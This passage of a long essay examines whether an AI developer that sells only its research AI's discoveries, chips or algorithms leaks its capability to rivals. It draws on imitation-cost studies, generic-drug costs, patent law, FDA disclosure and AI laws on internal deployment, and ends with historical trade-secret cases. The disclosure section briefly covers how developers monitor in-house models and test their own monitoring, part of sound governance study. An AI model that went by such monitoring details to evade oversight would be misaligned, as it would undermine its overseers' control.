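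The cases are also a biased sample, because people notice when a rival catches up and have less to write about when nobody does. All the cases come from a close race. If a competitor quickly matched a sole owner that had been years ahead, that would be stronger evidence of a leak.

### Why a challenger needs compute

A competitor that knows something is possible may still be unable to afford the search. Hindustan Times quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying the computing for the Navier–Stokes effort cost "emphatically in the millions of dollars". His colleague Sébastien Bubeck said this was about 1,000 times what OpenAI had spent on earlier mathematical results. OpenAI says the agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this one problem.

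If the work divides evenly, a university with an equally good model but only 100 agents instead of 10,000 would need 8,800 hours, or about a year, instead of 88 hours. In practice, the university's model would also be worse, because OpenAI used one well ahead of anything it had released.

In the model with ten approaches, a company with $10 billion can try all ten at once, which costs more than trying them in turn but takes only as long as a single trial. It still makes $2 billion. A challenger with $2 billion can try only two, so even after the existence proof it has a 20% chance of success. A hint that rules out five approaches raises that chance to 40%.

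A challenger may also have to pay more for each trial, because it rents chips or uses them less efficiently. At $3 billion a trial, the average search costs $16.5 billion, so it isn't worth starting for a $12 billion prize even if the challenger is certain that one approach works. With the hint, the average cost falls to $9 billion, and the search is worth starting. Challengers with little compute therefore gain less from learning that something works, and depend more on learning how it works.

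DeepSeek is only a partial exception. It had fewer advanced chips than its American competitors, but it already had V3, a strong general model, and trained R1 from it. A group without such a model could not have done much with the news about o1. OpenEvolve's developers needed little compute of their own because other companies sold access to capable language models. They could not have used a model that its owner kept in-house.

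In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis with Impagliazzo, says that releasing a proof is important but doesn't give others equal access to the tools that produced it. Impagliazzo adds that when a human solves a problem, the thought process they share is often worth more than the solution. He thinks access to the model is the nearest substitute.

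A challenger can wait for compute to get cheaper and will still know that the result is possible. If the cost of a trial fell from $3 billion to $1.5 billion in a year, the average search would cost $8.25 billion. That search would be profitable if more than $8.25 billion of the prize remained after the owner's extra year of sales.

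## Do copies of the results help rivals build the same research capability?

Rivals can often copy a product faster and more cheaply than its inventor developed it. Whether the copy helps them invent the next product depends on what the original is for.

### What an imitation costs

In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) were the first economists to measure the cost of imitating a product. They collected figures on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the firms that developed the other 14 estimated what imitating those would take.

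On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long, according to Mansfield's later summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. The costs include research, a prototype, factory equipment, the marketing launch and any work needed to get around a patent. For about half of the products, though, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original development. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much, often because competitors lacked know-how that the innovator had gained from making related products.

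Patents slowed imitators less than one might expect. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, and by about 30% for prescription drugs. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker, because the innovator would have had to disclose a secret.

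These figures are all for single products. If a product took five years to develop and a competitor starts copying it the day it goes on sale, the average imitation arrives three and a half years later. The competitor then has to start again with the next product, so imitation can be a good business, but the competitor always remains behind.

### Copying a pill

A simple pill is now much cheaper to copy than the 1981 averages suggest. Sertkaya, Lord and Berger (2021), in *Cost of Generic Drug Development and Approval*, a report for the US health department, estimated what it takes to bring out a generic version of a simple pill that is no longer under patent:

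1. The company analyses the brand-name drug and shows that its own active ingredient is equivalent (5.5 months, $1 million).
2. It develops a formulation, the mixture of active and inactive ingredients that makes up the pill (21 months, $350,000).
3. It compares its pill with the original in laboratory tests and checks that the pill doesn't deteriorate (2 months, $130,000).
4. It makes a larger batch for further tests (2 months, $525,000).
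5. It applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, and waits for approval (28.4 months, $422,000).

Only about 53% of attempts get through all five steps. Including the failures and what the money could have earned elsewhere roughly doubles the cost. For comparison, *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of a new drug, and ASPE, the health department's policy office, gives average times for the stages of development.

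| | Simple generic pill | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | $2.4 million | $172.7 million |
| With failures and the cost of capital | $5.3 million | $879.3 million |
| Time | 4.9 years | About 10.5 years |

The generic costs come from a table in the 2021 report, whose text gives somewhat higher totals of $2.6 million and $6.5 million. The copy takes about half as long as the discovery and, on either set of figures, costs less than 1% as much once failures and the cost of capital are included.

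Much of the saving comes from the law. Before the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company copying a drug usually had to run its own animal studies and human trials. Now it only has to show that its version contains the same ingredient and acts the same way in the body, so it can rely on the original company's evidence that the drug is safe and works. The 1981 study came before that change, and its figures also included the cost of factories and marketing. These two differences probably explain most of the gap between 65% and 1%.

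More complicated drugs are harder to copy. For drugs with complex active ingredients, such as the multiple sclerosis treatment Copaxone, Sertkaya and colleagues double their estimate of the cost of matching the ingredient to $2 million and allow nearly three years for the formulation. Center Forward, an American policy organisation, estimates that developing a biosimilar, a near-copy of a biologic drug, takes roughly eight to ten years. It estimates about ten years for a completely new therapy, so copying a biologic saves little time.

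None of the five steps involves choosing a target or searching for a molecule. A company could copy a hundred pills and become very good at making them without getting better at discovering drugs. It could spend its profits on research, but it would have to build or buy the research capability like anyone else.

### Products that are used for research

A buyer can use a chip, a laboratory instrument, an enzyme or a faster algorithm to discover other things, so these products can be inputs to research. Economists would call a pill a consumption good, since the patient who takes it uses it up, and most buyers have no research use for it.

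Taq polymerase, an enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium, is a good example. Biologists copy DNA by repeatedly heating it to separate the strands and cooling it so that an enzyme can build new ones. The enzymes they first used broke down in the heat, so someone had to add more in every cycle. Taq polymerase survives the heat, which let machines run the cycles automatically. A laboratory that bought it in the late 1980s could run many more experiments without knowing how anyone had found the enzyme.

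Some inventions provide a new way of inventing. In a 1957 study, the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". It was a way of crossing inbred lines to breed a good variety for each locality. Farmers who bought the seed got higher yields but not the means to produce more of the seed, because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less and seed companies could keep the parent lines to themselves.

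In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), Cockburn, Henderson and Stern applied the idea to AI, arguing that AI's effect as a general-purpose "method of invention" might be even larger than its effect on the efficiency of the existing economy. They also expected companies to race to control the most important datasets and algorithms, because mastering this kind of research could be so profitable. An owner that keeps its research AI in-house is doing what they predicted. Its position is also similar to the seed company's, as long as it sells only the results of the AI's research.

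But a research AI can also invent things that are useful for research. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, Google's main AI model. Google DeepMind said this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Anyone who can read such an algorithm can copy it exactly. If the algorithm makes AI cheaper to train, it is also an algorithmic insight, so an owner who sells it is selling a small part of the research capability.

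### A rival that buys the chips

Suppose the owner's AI designs a chip that does twice as much computing per dollar as any other, and the owner sells the chip. A rival that buys copies learns little about how the AI designed them, but can still use them to train its own models.

In the earlier example, a challenger with $2 billion knew that one of ten equally promising approaches would work. Each cost $1 billion to try, so it could try only two and had a 20% chance of success. A leaked hint that ruled out five raised its chance to 40%. If computing is the whole cost of a trial, the new chip cuts that cost to $500 million. The challenger can then try four of the ten, which also gives it a 40% chance. Buying the chips helps it as much as the leak would have, although the owner has revealed no secrets.

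The benefit is smaller if research has other large costs. If computing makes up a share s of the cost, and the new chip makes computing k times cheaper, then:

new cost = old cost × (1 − s + s/k)

If computing makes up 60% of the cost, a chip that is twice as good lowers the cost of a trial to $700 million. The challenger can still complete only two trials, with $600 million left over. The same formula works for other research inputs. If one step takes up 5% of a laboratory's budget, an enzyme that halves the cost of that step makes the laboratory's research only 2.5% cheaper.

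Google already sells its rivals chips that AI helped design. It says it has used AlphaChip to help lay out several generations of its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, is a major customer. AlphaChip's method is public, but the chips would be just as useful to Anthropic if Google had kept the method secret.

A rival with enough chips still needs good algorithms, data and staff. In the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), the former DeepMind researcher Ioannis Antonoglou says that AI has always been about who has the most compute and who can use it better. Buying chips doesn't make a company better at using them, so it helps most when the buyer already has good algorithms, data and staff, as Anthropic does.

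### What it costs to keep research inputs in-house

The owner could respond by selling only consumption goods, such as drugs, and keeping chips and other research inputs for itself. Google's history with TPUs gives some idea of how much revenue the owner would give up.

The idea for the TPU goes back to 2013, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Is Using Nvidia’s Playbook to Build a Rival AI Chip Business*. Jeff Dean, one of Google's leading scientists, was working on speech recognition and considered how much computing Google would need to offer it widely. Google began using TPUs in its own data centres in 2015 and renting them to outsiders through its cloud service in 2018, but it didn't sell the chips themselves for years after that.

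In November 2025, The Decoder's *Google Cloud aims to capture ten percent of Nvidia's annual revenue with TPUs* reported that Google was discussing letting Meta and others run TPUs in their own data centres. Executives reportedly thought this could help Google bring in a tenth as much annual revenue as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in its latest full financial year, so a tenth would be about $13 billion a year.

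Forecasts have risen sharply since then. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* cites an August 2026 estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that Google's TPU-related revenue will reach $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın TPU satışları hızla büyüyor* reports that about $27 billion of the 2027 figure would come from sales other than cloud rental. If the forecast is right, Google would give up $84 billion of revenue in 2027 by keeping TPUs entirely in-house, or about $27 billion by renting them out but not selling them. Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* reports that Google first delivered TPUs to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026 and had so far earned only a little from them.

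Google would lose less than the lost revenue, because it could use the chips itself. TPUs are so scarce that its own researchers have to queue for them. Andrew Dai, who wanted to make AI better at understanding images, told the Los Angeles Times that he left to start a company because he didn't expect to get enough computing power at Google. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni says that "every TPU has three suitors". Google's researchers, search business and cloud customers all want the chips.

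When chips are this scarce, each one that Google sells to a rival is one fewer for its own research. If Google could make as many as it liked, selling them would pay for more. Morgan Stanley expects a gross margin of 30% on the $27 billion of sales, so a chip sold for $100 would cost $70 to make. The profit from ten sales would pay for about four more chips for Google. The rival would still gain more chips than Google, though Google might be happy with that if it had a large lead.

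Google seems to want to do both. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that its first priority was to allocate enough computing to compete at the frontier of AI, and Network World notes that Google keeps most of its TPUs for its own use or for cloud rental. Renting has some advantages for an owner worried about rivals, since it can stop renting and customers never get a chip to take apart. But a rival can train a model just as well on a rented chip as on one it owns.

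An owner could also refuse to sell to rivals and supply everyone else. This may preserve less revenue than it seems to, because the companies that will pay most for a research input are often the ones doing similar research. In April 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Anthropic, a rival of Google, was the only significant outside customer for Google's TPUs. Huang had a reason to play down a competitor, and Google has been seeking other customers. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reports that another rival will be one of them, but it relies on one unnamed source and doesn't give the terms.

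Google's willingness to supply its rivals with chips doesn't show that the sole owner of a much better chip would do so. If Google refused to supply Anthropic or OpenAI, they could buy more chips from Nvidia. Anna Goldie, who helped develop AlphaChip and left Google to co-found a start-up, said she found about as much computing power outside the company as Google had offered her to stay. A sole owner would have more reason to keep its chip, because rivals couldn't get an equivalent elsewhere. But it would also give up more money by keeping the chip, since buyers would pay more for it.

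Such an owner could still earn a lot from consumption goods such as medicines, on which the world spends well over $1 trillion a year. But a new drug takes about ten years to reach the market, while the owner can sell a chip as soon as a factory makes it. An owner that needs income soon will therefore be tempted to sell the products that help its rivals most, such as chips.

### Where different artifacts fall

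A consumption good can sometimes also be a research input. Rapamycin is a drug that helps prevent patients from rejecting transplanted kidneys. Biologists investigated what it acts on and found a protein, now called mTOR, that helps control how cells grow. But it is hard to see how a drug would help anyone build a better AI.

The table compares the main kinds of artifact. The entries on copying drugs are based on the figures above, while those on instruments, enzymes and algorithms are judgements.

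| Artifact | Ease of copying | What the copy teaches | Does it help build a rival capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pill | Easy once patents expire: about five years and a few million dollars | The molecule and its target | Hardly at all |
| Biologic drug | Hard: roughly eight to ten years | The protein, its target and how to produce something similar | Hardly at all |
| Chip | Very hard without an advanced factory, but rivals can buy or rent it | The layout, but little about how anyone designed it | Yes, a lot: it provides more compute for the same money |
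| Laboratory instrument | Moderate to hard, but rivals can buy it | How the instrument works | Somewhat: it provides experimental data faster or more cheaply |
| Enzyme used as a tool | Usually easy: a laboratory can read its sequence and grow it in bacteria | The sequence and what the enzyme does | Somewhat, for research in biology |
| Faster algorithm | Trivial once published, harder if sold only inside a program | The whole algorithm, but not how anyone found it | Yes, if it makes AI cheaper to train or run; otherwise little |

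## What does the law make the seller disclose?

An owner that sells only its AI's discoveries can still be required to disclose information that a buyer couldn't get by examining the product. This can happen when the owner applies for patents on what it sells, as it will usually want to, or seeks the regulator's approval it needs to sell a drug. Some recent laws that cover AI used in-house can also require such disclosure.

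### The patent bargain

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after the application. In return, the inventor has to publish how to make and use it. Section 112 of the US patent statute requires a description clear enough "to enable any person skilled in the art" to do so. The inventor also has to describe the best way they know of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 a patent can't be invalidated for leaving this out.

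For a new drug, the invention is usually the molecule, and the patent has to give its structure, a way to make it and a use for it. Kangxin's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* points out that no rule requires a patent on a drug compound to disclose how the compound was discovered. Even companies that develop drugs using only AI usually leave out the details of their AI methods. Under Section 103 of the statute, the way someone made an invention can't count against its patentability, so a molecule that a chemist found by luck is as patentable as one that took ten years of work.

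A patent can still reveal more than the pill does. Drug patents often list dozens or hundreds of related molecules, with measurements of how strongly each one acts on the target, and public databases collect these measurements. If each of the 50 drugs in the earlier comparison came with 200 such molecules, a rival could train its AI on 10,000 measured examples instead of 50. This would help the rival's AI predict which similar molecules hit the same 50 targets, but it wouldn't show how the owner chose those targets or what else the owner's AI tried.

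The more the owner claims in a patent, the more it has to disclose. The drug company Amgen claimed every antibody that binds to a certain part of a protein called PCSK9 and blocks its effect on cholesterol, but gave the sequences of only 26. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled the claims invalid because Amgen had not taught others how to make the whole class. An owner whose AI can find any antibody of a given kind can claim the whole class and publish enough of its method for others to find the rest. Or it can claim only the antibodies it has found and keep the method secret, though rivals may then look for antibodies it missed.

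Inventors can also combine patents with trade secrets. *Data-Generating Patents* (Simon and Sichelman, 2017) argues that the two can complement each other because disclosure requirements are not always strict. Myriad Genetics, for instance, held patents on genes linked to breast cancer but kept much of the data from its tests in a private database. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes a mixture of patents and trade secrets as one successful approach for life-science companies with new AI methods.

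### Bayer v. Housey

An owner could also patent the search method itself, but it would have to publish the method and, as an American case shows, might get little protection in return.

Housey Pharmaceuticals owned four patents on a way of testing whether a substance affects a particular protein. A researcher applies the substance to two lines of cells, one of which produces more of the protein than the other, and compares how they respond. Bayer sued in March 2001 to have the patents declared invalid and not infringed, and Housey responded by accusing Bayer of infringing them (*Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, a 2003 decision by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases).

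Part of Housey's case relied on section 271(g), which makes it an infringement to import, sell or use in the United States a product "made by" a process with a US patent. Congress wrote this rule to stop companies from using a patented process abroad and shipping the goods home. Housey argued that it covered two things:

- the information that a substance acts on a protein, which Bayer had allegedly obtained with the patented method and brought into the country
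- the drug that Bayer had allegedly identified with the method and sold

The court rejected both arguments. It held that section 271(g) covers only manufactured physical goods, not information. The drug was a physical good, but the patented method had only helped to identify it, not to manufacture it.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2003) warned clients that the Federal Circuit's Bayer decision could let drug developers with overseas laboratories get around many patents on research methods. It thought the same reasoning would apply to DNA sequences and to information about the properties of materials. In 2015 the court cited Bayer when it ruled that the US trade commission can't block digital models that arrive electronically, because they are not tangible articles.

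An AI is even easier to use abroad than a laboratory method. If an owner patented its AI's search method, a rival could read the patent, run the method in a data centre in another country and email the resulting molecule's structure home. Under the Bayer ruling, neither the email nor the drug would infringe the patent under section 271(g). Running the method inside the United States would still infringe it, but the owner would have trouble finding out. Housey said it had asked Bayer which methods its facilities used, and that Bayer had not told it.

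A company that keeps a method secret risks someone else discovering it independently and patenting it, though US law gives a defence to a company that was already using it commercially at least a year earlier. The company may also be unable to patent the method later. Celanese sold its sweetener while keeping the process secret, then applied for patents on the process. The Federal Circuit ruled in 2024 that it was too late, because Celanese had been selling sweetener made by the process for more than a year before applying. It is less clear that selling a drug would count as selling the search that found it. Despite these risks, an owner that doesn't expect a search patent to stop anyone gives up little by keeping the method secret.

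### If no human conceived the invention

An AI's owner may find it harder to patent the molecule if the AI invented it alone. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for two US patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit ruled that an inventor has to be a human being, because the statute calls the inventor an "individual". The court did not decide whether people can patent what they invent with an AI's help.

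The US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on that question in February 2024 and replaced it in November 2025. The new guidance treats an AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the same test as for any other invention. A person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. Examiners normally presume that the people named in an application are the real inventors.

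A chemist who asks an AI for variants of a molecule, studies them and modifies one probably passes this test. It is much less clear that a manager passes it by asking for "a drug for lung scarring" and accepting the first molecule the AI designs. The owner's claim to a patent weakens as the AI does more of the research by itself. An in-house AI that works without human direction could therefore produce valuable discoveries that nobody can patent.

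Patent protection matters most for products that competitors can copy by examining them. If an AI invents a new alloy and no one can patent it, a competitor can buy a sample, analyse it and sell copies. Drugs have some protection even without a patent. For five years after the FDA approves a new small-molecule drug, generic companies can't use the original company's evidence to get a copy approved. For a biologic, the period is 12 years. A competitor could run its own trials instead, but it would then lose most of the savings that make generic drugs cheap.

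The owner's best response is to keep people involved in the research and record what they contribute. But a company that wants to overturn the patent can argue in court that no human conceived the invention, and demand records such as the prompts, logs and laboratory notes. Judges usually restrict who can read such material, often to outside lawyers and experts, but the dispute could still reveal details of the search that the patent application didn't have to include.

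### What drug regulators publish

A company applying to sell a drug must tell the FDA far more than it tells the public, including the complete manufacturing process and the results of animal and human tests. After approval, the FDA publishes its scientists' reviews but removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information. FDA regulations specifically protect manufacturing methods and quality controls. The European Medicines Agency also publishes clinical trial reports with commercially confidential parts removed.

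Neither the public nor the FDA normally learns how an AI found the molecule. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed asking for details of AI models whose results support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but it excluded the use of AI in drug discovery.

Drug regulation helps competitors judge how good the owner's AI is. US law requires companies to register most drug trials beyond Phase I on a public website and eventually post the results. Competitors can therefore count failures as well as successes, at least from Phase II onwards, and Phase II is the stage that best tests whether an AI chose the right target. In 2025 the FDA also began publishing the letters in which it declines to approve drugs. The owner could still hide designs that failed before they were tested in patients.

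### AI laws and in-house use

Patent offices and drug regulators deal with what the AI discovers. A few newer rules deal with the AI itself, even if no outsider can use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. Three of them were already law or had official approval:

| Rule | What it requires on in-house use | Who sees it |
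|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | A document on how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including from in-house use | The public |
| | A summary of its in-house risk assessments every quarter; incident reports, normally within 15 days | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | A similar document | The public |
| | Similar summaries every quarter; incident reports within 72 hours; registration, with renewal every two years | State officials |
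| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | A general description of its safety processes; reports of serious incidents | EU officials |

The New York law takes effect in January 2027. The EU code applies to developers that sign it and explains how they can comply with the EU's AI Act.

Nothing in the table requires a developer to publish its weights, training methods or data. The public documents describe how a company manages risk. More specific documents go to officials in confidence, and in the two states even these are only summaries that omit the underlying test results. California also lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. A competitor that read every public document would learn little about how to build the AI.

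A company that stops selling access also has less to report. California and New York require a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to a third party. The EU code requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities only when the developer places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper think that using a model in-house in the EU often counts as placing it on the market, because the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but nobody has tested this in court. The Act can also cover foreign companies if people in the EU use their AI's output. It is unclear whether a drug designed by an AI counts as "output".

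Kwon and Casper identify three gaps. First, it is often unclear which in-house systems the rules cover. Both states require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. A company could use a model for months and maintain that it was still only testing it.

An in-house system can also change continuously. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to more of the company's other systems. By March the model may be able to do much more, although no single change was large enough to report under the company's own criteria. The next quarterly summary will cover the model, but the model may have changed again by the time officials read the summary.

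The third is that officials can't ask about a system they don't know exists. Users, researchers and journalists write about models that companies sell access to, but not about models used only in-house. New York's register will show which companies build advanced models, but not which models they use in-house. A bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 would go further than the state laws by letting officials demand code, training data and weights. But the bill could block only the release of a model to outsiders, so a company that never released one could ignore the demand for years without anyone noticing.

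Another gap in California's law is that it requires the quarterly summaries only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that earned nothing while it built a powerful AI, as Safe Superintelligence plans to do, would not have to submit them.

Rules written before these laws were also open to interpretation. Stix and colleagues reviewed over 20 American and European legal texts, some of them only proposals, and found that most could be read as covering in-house use. But a law can cover in-house use without requiring the owner to publish anything, so that reading doesn't settle much for an owner that wants secrecy.

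### What more could developers disclose?

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions that developers should answer about the models they use for AI research and other sensitive work. They include models that are also on sale, because a model can be risky in-house whether or not outsiders have access to it. The developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. The questions fall into four groups:

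- **Capabilities:** how the models score on tests of AI research and programming, how they differ from the public models, and what share of in-house computing goes to them
- **Usage:** what work they do, how long they run without human direction, and how much of their work on the training process an expert reviews
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring
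- **Governance:** which uses it forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour

Some of the answers would be useful to competitors. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that figures on computing could reveal a new training run long before a release, and that a sudden shift of computing towards in-house research could push rivals to do the same. Details of how a company uses AI could show where in the training process it has found AI helpful, including uses its rivals have not thought of. Such details come closer to revealing the method than anything the current laws require companies to disclose. For example, a rival that learned that another company's AI now writes most of its training problems would know what to try, though not how to do it well.

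The proposal is for developers to publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or independent evaluators. Developers could also delay some disclosures. If a company will answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would start with four that don't require it to explain how it trained the models: what behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, how the in-house models' abilities differ from those of the public ones, what safety measures it uses, and how much of the change to its training process a human expert reviews.

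This arrangement is already partly in use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable in-house models for a joint risk assessment. Such access would expose more than any published report, but only to a few people who have agreed to keep secrets. It would also address a concern raised by Charnock and colleagues that outsiders can't easily check whether written reports are true.

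### OpenAI publishes its training scores

In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed more than the law requires. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measurement the company had tracked privately for years. He conceded that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures mattered more. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets.

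The measurement, log-perplexity, is the same kind of loss that distillation reduces in a student model, averaged over the tokens. But OpenAI calculates it on text the model did not see in training, in this case a fixed sample of the company's own code. A lower score is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%.

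| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The last two rows come from the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on this score, until they are better at monitoring AI. If they agreed, an owner that sold only discoveries might have to report its score too.

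A competitor can't easily use the numbers to compare itself with OpenAI. It doesn't have OpenAI's private code, so it can't test its own model on the same sample. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers the companies' scores not directly comparable for now. The competitor could make a rough conversion by testing its own models that match GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ability on its own code.

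The trend is more informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period must have come mostly from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. The score then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards, and an unreleased model scores better still. So competitors now know that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is producing big gains again at OpenAI, and any that had given up on improving it might reconsider.

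That hints at the method only in broad terms. Some of the pattern may also be measurement error, as the researcher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. The score also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists OpenAI's own caveats, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score.

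Even a perfectly accurate score wouldn't show how OpenAI achieved it. Economists and AI researchers sometimes combine the two main sources of progress in one quantity:

effective compute = computing used × efficiency of the algorithms

A company can get the same effective compute by using ten times as much computing or by making its algorithms ten times as efficient, and it could reach the same score either way. OpenAI attributes its recent gains mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, but it doesn't say which techniques produced them.

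A competitor that could estimate how much computing OpenAI had used could work out roughly how efficient OpenAI's algorithms were. It would then know how large an improvement it was missing and could decide how much to spend looking for it. It would still have to find the improvement itself or learn it from someone who already knew.

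## If the products do not give the method away, what does?

A competitor that can't learn a method from a product may still learn it from someone who uses the method. In four well-documented cases, the product revealed little about how to make it. Outsiders still obtained the method in three of those cases, mostly through people who had seen it in use.

### Chinese porcelain

Chinese potters were making true porcelain by about the eighth century, and by the seventeenth century European merchants were shipping it home in huge quantities. A European potter could buy a cup, break it and study the pieces. But without modern chemistry he couldn't tell that the cup was made from a white clay called kaolin and a rock called petuntse, fired together at up to about 1,400°C. Distance probably protected the method better than any formal safeguard, since few foreigners travelled inland to Jingdezhen,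 the centre of the industry.

Europeans eventually worked out for themselves how to make true porcelain. In 1708 the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger and the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus made it in Dresden after testing how different clays and minerals behaved in extreme heat. The ruler of Saxony opened a factory at nearby Meissen in 1710.

A description of the Chinese method reached Europe soon afterwards. In *The First Letter from Père d'Entrecolles*, dated 1 September 1712, the French missionary François Xavier d'Entrecolles explained that he had learned how to make porcelain while visiting his converts at Jingdezhen, some of whom worked in the trade. He sent a second letter in 1722, along with a sample of kaolin. The letters contained mistakes, and he seems to have confused the two minerals. D'Entrecolles later became important to Sèvres, the French royal factory, but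 Sèvres didn't make true porcelain until the late 1760s, half a century after his first letter, because the French had no source of kaolin until it was found near Limoges.

To protect its method for making porcelain, Meissen put the factory in a castle and divided the recipe, so that one man knew how to make the paste and another the glaze. In 1719 a senior kiln worker, Samuel Stöltzel, left for a new factory in Vienna and helped it make true porcelain. European potters had failed for generations to copy porcelain from finished pieces, but a competitor learned the method from a Meissen worker within nine years of the factory's opening.

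Products hide their ingredients less well today than porcelain once did. A modern laboratory could identify the minerals in a cup within hours, though it would have more trouble working out how the potter prepared the clay and managed the kiln.

### Bessemer's bronze powder

Henry Bessemer, the English inventor later famous for his steelmaking process, started making bronze powder in the 1840s. The powder is finely divided brass, then used in gold paint and to decorate paper. It was expensive because German manufacturers hammered brass into thin leaf by hand and ground it up. Bessemer's first customer paid 80 shillings a pound. At ordinary wages, his machines could produce the powder for no more than a thirtieth of the selling price.

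Bessemer decided not to patent the machines. Anyone could have bought a copy of the patent for sixpence, used the machines abroad and shipped the powder to England, and he couldn't have proved from the powder which machines had made it. He relied on secrecy instead:

- He drew every part of every machine himself and ordered the parts from engineers in Manchester, Glasgow, Liverpool and London, so that no engineer could guess what they were for.
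- He assembled the machines with his wife's three brothers, whom he paid far more than manual workers earned.
- The factory had one outside door and got most of its light from skylights. Each machine stood inside a case in its own locked room, and the man who ran the steam engine worked behind a wall.
- The machines ran almost unattended, so the three brothers could do work that would otherwise have taken 70 or 80 men.

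According to Roth's *Sir Henry's Secret Pot of Gold*, only five people ever entered the factory, and the secret lasted more than 35 years. The secrecy seems to have ended without a known theft. By the time Bessemer wrote his memoirs, the powder sold for less than three shillings a pound, so other manufacturers must have had a cheap process.

Competitors tried to get the secret from people. A man from Bavaria watched the factory from a pub across the road and offered the engine driver a reward for the name of whoever had built the machines. Bessemer met the man under a false name and described a method that didn't work. Years later, when Bessemer visited Nuremberg, a workman from a bronze factory in nearby Fürth claimed that Bessemer had offered him 2,000 thalers to help set up a factory in England. The magistrate dismissed the charge. Roth takes both stories from Bessemer's memoirs, which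 may flatter their author, but nobody in either story tries to learn the process from the powder.

### Premarin

Premarin, a hormone drug made from mares' urine, went on sale in 1942. Its maker, Wyeth, extracted the hormones at a plant in Brandon, Manitoba, and for half a century no competitor brought out a natural generic version. The drug itself was hard to analyse, and in 1997 the FDA refused to approve synthetic copies because nobody had fully identified its active ingredients.

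A small company called Natural Biologics then succeeded quickly. According to the appeal court decision in *Wyeth v. Natural Biologics, Inc* (Judge Heaney, 2005), its founder, David Saveraid, had spent most of his career in agricultural sales and had never worked in chemistry. He began looking into the business in 1991. In October 1994 he started talking to a former Wyeth chemist, and within a year his company was producing material that was the same as Premarin.

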